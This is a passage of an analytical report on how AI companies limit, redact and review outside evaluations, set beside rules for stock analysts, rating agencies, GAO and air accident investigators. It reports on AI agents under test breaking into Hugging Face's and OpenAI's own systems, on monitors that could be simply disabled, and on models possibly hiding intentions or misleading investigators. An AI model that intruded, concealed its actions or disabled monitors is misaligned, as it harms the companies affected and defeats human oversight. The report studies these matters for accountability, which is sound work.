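The legal duty to publish therefore achieved less than lawmakers probably hoped, partly because the city kept no central list of tools or audits. Both Wright and colleagues and Groves and colleagues recommend a single public repository. It would need to list every audit that companies commissioned, because otherwise the audits they chose not to post would still be missing.

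Companies also influenced the audits through the data they provided. Employers usually rent their hiring software from a vendor, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were often reluctant to hand over the records. One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with data at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem. Another said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results. That auditor denied ever doing this, but readers of the published report could not check.

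### HireVue and pymetrics

Two earlier audits of hiring software show how much publication terms can affect what readers learn. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates from recorded interviews, hired the algorithm auditing company ORCAA and announced the results in January 2021. Alex Engler (2021), in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, objected to how HireVue described the results. ORCAA had looked at one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, but HireVue presented the audit as support for its assessments in general. Anyone who wanted to check had to get the report from HireVue and accept restrictions on its use.

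A company in this position can shape how the public sees the audit without changing the report, because most people will read only the announcement. Those who do read the report can't easily show others where the two differ. SecureBio's practice of publishing its own statement alongside the company's would have helped here.

The company pymetrics, which screened job candidates with short computer games, agreed to more open terms. Before starting their audit, researchers at Northeastern University negotiated the right to publish whatever they found. The resulting academic paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), set out the audit's questions, methods and results. It reported that the software did test its models for bias against the 0.8 threshold, as pymetrics claimed.

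However, pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The audit also left out important questions, such as whether the games predicted who would be good at a job. Because the results were favourable, we can't know how the company would have behaved under the agreement if the researchers had found that its bias checks didn't work.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

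A contract can also prevent evaluators from disclosing who paid for their work. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The announcement included a FrontierMath score of about 25%, far above what earlier models had achieved.

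Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch later acknowledged the restriction and said it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back from OpenAI as a check.

The arrangement harmed readers because Epoch couldn't tell them a fact they needed to judge the benchmark's independence. Nobody has shown that it also inflated o3's score. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published a year later would allow something similar, because they make the agreement's terms confidential.

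### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They published their results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

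The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the records.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records were from July 7 or later. OpenAI said that related activity had begun in May and that the agents' compromise of its own systems had continued after July 13, but both were out of scope.

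The two sides also agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what reasons the agents gave, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for this kind of investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. They left out three other topics from METR's proposal:

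- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it.

The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. They couldn't run new tests on the research model behind about 95% of the agents either. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

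### What OpenAI could remove

Wijk and colleagues had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to the report's redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

Some of the redactions are easy to see. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. Readers can follow the argument but can't check whether each paraphrase is fair. OpenAI also removed parts of the description of the investigators' methods and some context about how the main model was trained and used.

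The investigators published an unusually detailed timeline of the drafts they sent.

| Draft sent in August 2026 | What it contained | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1 | A first report, with doubts about whether the data were complete | Comments on August 2 |
| August 2 | Significant revisions | An invitation to return |
| August 7 | An expanded report, noting that the records covered a minority of the relevant activity | Comments, redactions and another invitation on August 12 |
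| August 13 | Revisions, with a detailed request for data | Agreement the next day to supply most of the data |
| August 19 | A report based on the larger dataset | Comments and redactions on August 20 |
| August 21 | Further revisions | Redactions and final edits on August 24 |

Some of these exchanges clearly improved the report. By August 7, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After they listed this as a limitation, OpenAI let them return and gave them more. They eventually had about 1,300 records, which they believed captured a little over 90% of the activity. If OpenAI had first read the report at publication, the public would have received a much less complete account.

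But OpenAI's comments went beyond missing data and secrets. Wijk and colleagues say that in response they corrected errors and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Some of those edits may have made a difficult report easier to read and others may have made it more favorable to OpenAI, but the timeline doesn't show which edits had which effect.

### The dispute over independence

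Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI had limited the dates and questions it covered, could cut the text, and could choose not to invite the investigators back. They also pointed out that OpenAI gained good publicity from an outside investigation that couldn't examine some of the company's most important failures. A few thought the investigators should have asked to study earlier events and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

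They were also troubled that the investigators had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of that same model. Wijk and colleagues also warned that the model had made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The investigators could not have read so many records by hand in six days, so the short visits made relying on a model hard to avoid.

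The investigators said that METR's usual need for good relations with AI companies influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. So did their worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions, thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming, and thought the investigation set a strong precedent.

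The investigators' best defence is that they told readers about the limits. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which came out on the same day. But because the two reports were published together, readers could have wrongly assumed that the investigators endorsed OpenAI's. The investigators had not seen that report beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims.

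The critics' objection to the scope seems stronger than their objection to the redactions. The investigators knew what OpenAI had removed and could say whether it mattered, but they couldn't do this for questions they had never examined. The redaction statement would still be true if the incident were one of a long series, because the investigators had no permission to look for a pattern. "Independent" fairly describes who did the analysis, but readers could easily take it to mean that the investigators also chose what to investigate.

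### Why altered conclusions are hard to find

None of these cases shows that a company made an AI evaluator reverse or soften a conclusion. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, METR has said the same about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and evaluators have published findings unfavorable to companies. But the evaluators giving these assurances depend on companies for future access.

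Outsiders can't yet check whether OpenAI's review changed the report on the Hugging Face investigation. They would need to compare the published report with the six drafts the investigators sent to OpenAI, and those drafts are private. Researchers studying antidepressants were able to make a similar check using the FDA's records.

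## How do other professions let the subject of a report check its facts?

Stock analysts, credit rating agencies, government auditors and air accident investigators can let the subject of a report read some or all of it before publication, but none needs the subject's approval to publish. They protect their conclusions in different ways. Analysts hide the conclusion from the company. Rating agencies reveal it but need to wait only about a day for corrections. Government auditors and accident investigators usually share the whole draft and put the subject's objections on record.

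### Stock analysts

Banks and brokers employ analysts who study a company and advise investors on whether to buy its shares. A typical report includes a rating, such as "buy" or "sell", and a price target, the price the analyst expects the shares to reach. In the United States, these firms must follow the rules of FINRA, a non-profit body through which the securities industry regulates itself. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, the government's markets regulator.

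FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* allows a company to review a draft report about itself only to verify facts. The analyst's firm can send it sections of the report, but not the summary, the rating or the price target. A carmaker could therefore correct the number of cars it sold last year without learning that the analyst was about to advise investors to sell its stock.

The company might still guess the rating and try to talk the analyst out of it, so the rule also makes the rating harder to change. The firm must give its own legal or compliance staff a complete draft before the company sees anything. If the research department later wants to change the rating or price target, it must justify the change in writing and get written authorisation from those staff. The firm must keep the drafts and the final report for three years, so a regulator who suspected pressure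 could check whether the rating changed after the company saw its sections.

Investors can't make the same check. The rule doesn't require the firm to publish the drafts, or even to tell readers that the company saw part of one. It also sets no time limit for the company's review, although the company has no right to delay the report.

The previous version of the rule, FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, already barred firms from showing a company the summary, rating or price target in a report about it. The SEC approved a stricter replacement in July 2015 (SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2015)). The new rule removed firms' permission to notify a company of a rating change, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2015). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* explains that a firm's investment bankers could also no longer review a report, even for factual accuracy.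 Bankers earn fees from the companies that analysts write about, and they usually know less than the company does about its own sales figures, so letting them check facts added a lot of potential pressure on analysts for little gain in accuracy.

These rules were a response to biased research published during the dot-com boom. Twelve firms that had published it accepted special restrictions in a 2002 settlement. The SEC has since agreed to end those restrictions, and FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argued that Rule 2241 and other regulations now protect the integrity of research at all firms. Cook was judging his own organization's rules, and even if he is right, the limits on company review were only one of many changes. The rules may also loosen, since FINRA listed "streamlining" its research rules among its priorities in October 2026.

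The rule forbids a firm's own employees to retaliate against an analyst for an unfavourable report, but it doesn't bind the company the analyst wrote about. That company can still retaliate by no longer returning the analyst's calls, a problem AI evaluators would recognise.

An analyst's firm can't quietly drop a company to avoid publishing bad news. If it stops covering a company, it must promptly tell its customers and issue a final report with a final rating. If a final report is impracticable, it must explain why it is ending coverage.

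### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The borrower often pays for the rating, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) acknowledges that this gives agencies a reason to be lenient.

Unlike a stock analyst, a rating agency in the EU must tell the borrower its rating and the main grounds for it at least a full working day before publication, during the borrower's working hours. This notice is meant to let the borrower point out factual errors, but it gives the borrower no right to a different rating.

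The minimum notice used to be 12 hours. The EU lengthened it because an agency could send the notice in the evening and publish the next morning, leaving the borrower little time to check the data. ESMA's *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, interprets the current rule as requiring at least 24 hours, counted from the start of the next working day if the notice arrives after hours. If an agency notifies a company at 8 p.m. on Monday and the company opens at 9 a.m., the agency must wait until 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It can publish sooner if the company confirms that it found no errors.

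The period is probably so short because of insider trading. Someone who knows a downgrade is coming can sell the borrower's bonds before the price falls, and the risk of a leak grows with every extra day. EU law treats an unpublished rating as inside information, and the agency may share it only with people the borrower has named for that purpose. A short period also limits lobbying. A company can spot a wrong figure for its debt in one day, but that would not have been enough time for the kind of campaign Boots waged against Betty Dong's study.

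*Rules on the presentation of credit ratings and rating outlooks*, the version of the EU's rules that Britain kept after leaving, requires a credit rating agency to state whether it disclosed a rating to the borrower and then amended it before publication. The agency doesn't have to describe the amendment, but readers who see that there was one know to ask about it.

The same rules address a problem much like silent exit. A borrower could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating, then hire the most generous one and never mention the others. Agencies must therefore disclose every borrower or debt instrument submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the borrower doesn't hire them for the final rating.

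ESMA has enforced the notice period, though slowly. On January 26, 2012, the rating agency Fitch told Slovenia that it intended to downgrade the country, but it didn't give its reasons until the next day. Slovenia asked for the 12 hours it was then due, but Fitch announced the downgrade about three hours after giving its reasons. In its *Public Notice* (2016), ESMA fined Fitch €60,000 for this, and another €825,000 for internal controls too weak to ensure that staff followed the 12-hour rule. ESMA did not find that the downgrade itself was wrong. The case concerned Slovenia's right to check the facts.

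The same notice included a €495,000 fine for leaks. Senior Fitch analysts had emailed senior people at Fimalac, one of Fitch's parent companies, about new and possible ratings of several European governments. These leaks came from the agency, so tighter limits on what borrowers could see would not have stopped them.

### Government audits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits American federal agencies for Congress. It also writes the standards for auditors of federal, state and local programmes, most recently *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). The Pentagon's contract auditors apply the standards' rules on comments to private defence contractors too, as govcwiki's *DCAA Audit Reports* shows.

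Under GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors should ask the audited body for its views on their findings, conclusions and recommendations, and include those views in the report, in full or as a summary. If the comments are valid and the evidence supports them, the auditors change the report. If the auditors disagree, they explain why. If the audited body refuses to comment or takes unreasonably long, the auditors can publish anyway and tell readers that it didn't comment.

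Before an agency sees a draft report, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) holds an "exit conference" with agency officials to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete, according to GAO's 2018 protocols. GAO staff may discuss preliminary conclusions at this meeting but don't provide them in writing. The agency later receives the full draft and usually has 7 to 30 days to comment. If GAO is worried about a leak, it can make officials read the draft in front of its staff and return every copy.

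A federal statute, U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports*, prevents an agency from using the comment period to stall a GAO report. GAO can give the agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not delay a report because comments are late. In the ENHANCE trial, by contrast, Merck and Schering-Plough could keep rechecking their ultrasound images without persuading an outside body that the checks justified the delay.

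The statute also requires GAO to state in the final report any significant change it made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, and the reason for the change. None of the AI agreements described so far provides for this disclosure. Members of Congress who requested the report can ask for the draft when the agency receives it, so they can check GAO's statement against the draft.

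Small edits can still escape notice. GAO's standards distinguish substantive comments from "technical comments", which correct facts or suggest editorial changes. GAO doesn't reproduce technical comments in its reports, and its auditors can choose whether to mention receiving any. An agency could therefore suggest 30 editorial changes that each soften a sentence slightly, and if GAO accepted them and no finding changed significantly, readers might never know. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report led to changes in emphasis and tone, the kind of edits GAO's system is worst at exposing.

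### Air accident investigations

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for air accident investigations. The country running an investigation, usually the one where the aircraft crashed, sends its draft final report to the other countries involved, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. The airline and the manufacturer can also comment, generally through their own governments.

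The other countries see the whole draft, including its conclusions about the causes, and have 60 days to comment. They may not release the draft without the investigating country's consent. If the investigating country agrees with a comment, it must amend the report to include the comment's substance. Otherwise, it must append the comment if the country that made it wishes. Appended comments must concern specific technical points on which the two countries couldn't agree, so a country can't use the appendix to complain about wording.

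This procedure broke down after the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The American investigation agency, the NTSB, thought Ethiopia's draft paid too little attention to human factors, including the crew's response. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 without appending the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB put them on its own website. Each government had an interest in the outcome, because Boeing is American and the Ethiopian state owns the airline, so readers were better off with both accounts. They got the NTSB's account only because the agency was free to publish it.

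ICAO can't fine a country that ignores the rule. Countries can also formally depart from ICAO's standards if they notify the other countries. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* is one published list of such departures.

### What the four systems have in common

| Work | What the subject sees | What the author may hold back | Time for review | Who decides on changes | What readers can see |
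|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock research | Sections of the draft, to verify facts | Summary, rating and price target, which the firm must withhold | No limit in the rule | The analyst's firm | Nothing about the review |
| EU credit ratings | The rating and its main grounds | The rest of the analysis | At least one full working day | The rating agency | Whether the borrower saw the rating and the agency then amended it |
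| GAO audits | Normally the full draft | Normally nothing | Usually 7 to 30 days | GAO | The agency's views, GAO's reply, and significant changes with reasons |
| Air accident reports | The full draft | Nothing | 60 days | The investigating country | Comments it did not accept, if the commenting country wants them appended |

The author has the final say in all four systems. Three of the four limit the time for review, and the length seems to depend on the material. Someone could profit from a leaked credit rating the same day, whereas engineers may need weeks to check an account of how an aircraft failed.

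All four treat factual corrections differently from disagreements about conclusions, though Annex 13 does so least strictly. FINRA's approach is the cleanest because the company doesn't see the rating during its review and so can't argue with it. But the company also can't point out that the analyst has drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts. GAO allows that objection and publishes it beside its own answer so that readers can judge. If an author shows the subject a conclusion but keeps the discussion private, the subject can dispute the conclusion and readers can't judge the exchange.

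Facts and conclusions can also be hard to separate. In the example of the disabled monitoring tool, a company that disputes two of the trials raises a question of fact that could change the main finding. FINRA's written authorisations and GAO's published reasons help here because they leave a record of why a conclusion changed.

The records differ most in who can read them. FINRA's are for compliance staff and regulators, while GAO's are largely public. An internal record can deter misconduct only if someone with authority might ask to see it. That is plausible for a brokerage firm, but much less so for an AI evaluator with no regulator.

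Each profession has legal authority behind its rules: the SEC oversees FINRA, ESMA can fine rating agencies, Congress wrote GAO's duties into law, and Annex 13 rests on a treaty. GAO and accident investigators also have legal powers to obtain evidence, so an agency or airline that dislikes one report can't refuse to take part in the next. An AI evaluator could copy any of these rules into a contract, but it would have to persuade the company to sign.

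## Who should decide what is confidential enough to remove?

An evaluator can refuse to give a company the right to approve its report, and it can limit how many days the company may delay publication. But it has to allow some redactions, because anyone with deep access to an AI company will learn trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could use. The contract therefore has to define what the company may remove, and a broad definition can let it remove the findings themselves. OpenAI's 2025 terms were this broad, since they treated anything a tester discovered about an unreleased model as confidential.

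A narrower definition still leaves hard cases. In the example of the disabled monitoring tool, the count of 12 in 40 trials is embarrassing, but it could also interest someone who wants to get past the tool. Even under SecureBio's rule against hiding unfavourable results, somebody has to judge a request to cut it, whether a regulator, the company or the evaluator. Any of them could allow a bad result to be cut, or a real secret or hazardous detail to be published.

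### A regulator rules on each cut

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. Under its Policy 0070, in effect since 2015, a company proposes redactions and the agency accepts or rejects them.

The policy defines commercially confidential information as non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's "legitimate economic interest", but it states that clinical data in general do not count. Without that exclusion, the definition could cover a failed trial, since evidence that a drug doesn't work can badly hurt the company developing it. The exclusion makes it hard for a company to keep trial results confidential, though it can still try to protect a manufacturing detail or an unpublished laboratory method.

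The company sends EMA a marked-up copy of the reports and a table that justifies each proposed cut. EMA's staff check whether the information is already public, for instance in a trial registry, and whether the company has explained the specific harm disclosure would cause. The company can respond to their objections before EMA decides. If the company still disagrees, it can ask the EU's courts to stop publication.

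EMA's 2018 report on the first year of publication covers 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages. The agency accepted 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds. Only about 130 pages, or 0.01%, had such a redaction.

If the companies had made the decisions, readers would have lost roughly four times as many passages. EMA may have misjudged some passages, and companies may have padded their lists because they expected most requests to fail. A supplier's name also counts as much as an important formula in the 24% figure. Still, the figure is good evidence that companies ask for much more than they can justify when they have little to lose by asking.

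Health Canada has gone further since 2019. Under its regulations, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once the department makes its final decision. The exceptions are information the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug, and descriptions of tests or methods that only that company uses. EMA considers whether disclosure would harm the company's legitimate interests, whereas Health Canada mostly considers the type of information, so a company cannot keep a bad result confidential by arguing that it would hurt sales.

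An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, under which test results stop being confidential when the company releases the model. It would need another trigger for models that the company uses only internally. Both drug regulators' rules also cover some withdrawn applications, so results can become public even if the product hasn't reached the market.

A regulator won't always favour openness, though. Before the new regulations, Health Canada refused to give the researcher Peter Doshi unpublished trial reports unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. Canada's Federal Court overturned that decision in 2018. Regulators can also run short of staff. EMA suspended most publication under Policy 0070 in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam. It published reports on COVID-19 products during the suspension, but did not resume publication for ordinary new drugs until September 2023.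 AI companies would release many models during a gap that long.

Drug reports are also a poor test of how well a regulator would handle hazardous information. A clinical report seldom contains anything that would help someone hurt people, but an AI evaluation might describe a way around a model's safeguards. An AI regulator would need staff who could recognise such a passage and computers secure enough to store it. The company would also need a chance to object before publication, as drug companies have.

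### The company cuts, and a regulator can see the original

The EU chose a faster procedure for very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year and, under Article 42, to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. They may first remove information themselves if they consider that publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users.

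The company must send the complete report to the European Commission and the regulator in its home country, with its reasons for the cuts, but it can publish the shorter version without their agreement. This protects secrets well because the company controls what is published. It also avoids waiting for a regulator to review a list of proposed cuts.

Article 42 protects readers less well. It doesn't define "confidential information", so a company could remove an unfavourable finding by calling it confidential. The regulators would have the full report and could challenge the removal, but only if someone compared the two versions and thought the difference worth disputing. A company that expects this comparison has a reason to remove only what is confidential, but readers of the public report can't tell whether anyone has compared the versions.

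California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, has more specific grounds for redaction but a weaker check. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

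Even if the original report is kept, a regulator does not automatically receive it. A state lawyer who suspected a company of hiding something would first need a reason to ask for the missing text. The description of each cut could provide that reason. For example, if a company marked a passage about its monitoring as a trade secret, a reader might reasonably wonder why a failure rate would be a trade secret.

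The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", but the attorney general could have requested a fuller copy with only the redactions required by federal law. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law.

The redaction terms in California's SB 53 apply to documents that developers publish about themselves. They don't limit what a company can remove from an outside auditor's report under a private contract, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Once audits are compulsory, a company can no longer refuse one because it dislikes the redaction rules, so lawmakers have more room to limit redactions.

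### The evaluator reads the full text and tells the public

Anthropic planned to redact parts of a risk report and, in August 2025, asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report that October with an internal review and a review by METR, which had read the text both with and without the redactions.

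In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR described the nature and extent of Anthropic's cuts, said whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, weighed Anthropic's interests against the public's, and considered whether any cut mattered to its disagreements with the report. The cuts were relatively small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered its data and trained its models, how the models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the text, so readers knew that the unmarked parts were complete.

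METR's opinion had some effect on the public version. Some of the missing passages explained why Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended that the public version summarise them. Anthropic then added a statement that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, along with some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. Readers still didn't get the estimate, which METR couldn't directly verify, but they learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

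The most useful discovery in that review came from METR asking whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had only checked the redactions would have missed this, because Anthropic hadn't known there was anything to redact.

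METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same four criteria. METR accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions on balance but thought that some information in one of them could be made public with little downside. It could state this view but had no power to restore the passage.

That review also shows how a company can keep information out of a public report without redacting it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR but left some of the answers out of its report. METR did not assess whether each answer should have been included. In one answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about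 mistakes in the report's other experiments.

This gap was wider in Anthropic's next report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a separate non-public document from Anthropic that included an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The section relied partly on evidence that the public couldn't see, but it had no marked redactions for METR to judge. A rule that covers only redactions would give a company a reason to move sensitive evidence into a separate file.

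### Publishing the review before and after the company's changes

A company that sees a critical review can fix its own report before the public reads either. This often improves the report, but readers may then think it was sound from the start. METR noted in a footnote to its 2025 review that an earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. Some of the final issues were new, so readers can't tell exactly which of the earlier issues Anthropic had resolved.

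In 2026, METR changed its practice by publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic sent METR the report on February 11, received a draft review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3. The updated review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, plus one that Anthropic had already resolved in private, all listed in an appendix. One of the significant issues it dropped was that Anthropic's argument depended too much on misalignment arising in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, when it could also arise earlier.

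METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it. This gives the company less to gain from fixing the report late. Readers can also see how the report changed. American government auditors must provide a similar record when an agency's comments change a finding, but here readers can read both versions in full.

METR did the same for the February report's section on automated research. In its original review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the evidence didn't adequately support that conclusion. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with it. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have had a harder time judging how carefully Anthropic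 had prepared its case.

Publishing two versions protects readers from undisclosed changes to the company's report, but not to the evaluator's. Anthropic checked both Opus 4.6 reviews before publication and could have vetoed either. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and told readers it had done so.

### Withheld examples that weakened METR's view

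In redaction statements, evaluators usually report that nothing important is missing. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, however, the missing material made Anthropic look worse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors AI agents that its staff use. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all of this use and that there were simple ways to disable it. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where future models might learn about them. That seems a sound reason, but the withheld material was also relevant to judging whether the monitoring worked.

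Jurkovic and colleagues, who had read the internal version, wrote that examples missing from the public one made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned from this to trust the monitoring less, without learning anything that would help someone evade it. They could not have learned this from a statement that some redactions were "relevant to monitoring", because the missing examples might equally have been reassuring.

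When a redaction affects a conclusion, evaluators should state whether the missing evidence supports or weakens it. This usually takes one sentence and gives an attacker very little information, though it will sometimes reveal too much.

Anthropic let the three METR researchers work from the internal report. They had no wider access to the company, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. If an example was missing from the internal report too, they probably had no way to know.

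### When most of the evidence is missing

In November 2026, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto this time. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

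The table compares what Anthropic could do to METR's own text in five publications with what it did.

| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot report, October 2025 | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
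| METR on risks from automated research, November 2026 | Redaction | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic removed the most when it did not have a veto, probably because METR knew more. The October reviewers had seen a report that Anthropic wrote with a public version in mind, while the November team had seen extensive internal data. Evaluators who gain better access should therefore expect more redactions, and the number of redactions is weak evidence of how well a company is behaving.

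Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason concerns safety as well as commercial interest, since faster progress at rival companies could make AI more dangerous. But METR had been asked to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and almost any detailed evidence of that might help a rival do the same. Anthropic's reason for redaction, though reasonable, therefore applied to most of the evidence for METR's finding.

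METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. This makes the redactions more serious, because another scientist who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

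Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued six weeks earlier that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a tough investigation from a friendly one, so a company can more safely choose a friendly evaluator. She recognises that redactions make complete openness impossible.

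Her argument shows that an evaluator's statement can't replace evidence that readers can check. Readers can still check most of the reasoning when METR says that five small cuts don't matter, but they mainly have METR's word when most of the important evidence is missing.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

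The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. The omission wasn't marked as a redaction, and readers learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions and could publish the comparison.

Giving an evaluator confidential material also creates a risk that someone will steal it. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report that attackers had stolen one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Companies will reasonably want to know how an evaluator stores their material before they let it read everything, and a small nonprofit may find it hard to match the companies' own security.

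### A confidential second reader

Readers would depend less on one evaluator if another trusted body could read the full text. In November 2026, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report.

White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote on December 4 that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and that Anthropic could not give it to the committee. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

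Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason doesn't answer this well, because members of Parliament are not rival developers. A better reason would be the risk of a leak, which grows with every additional reader.

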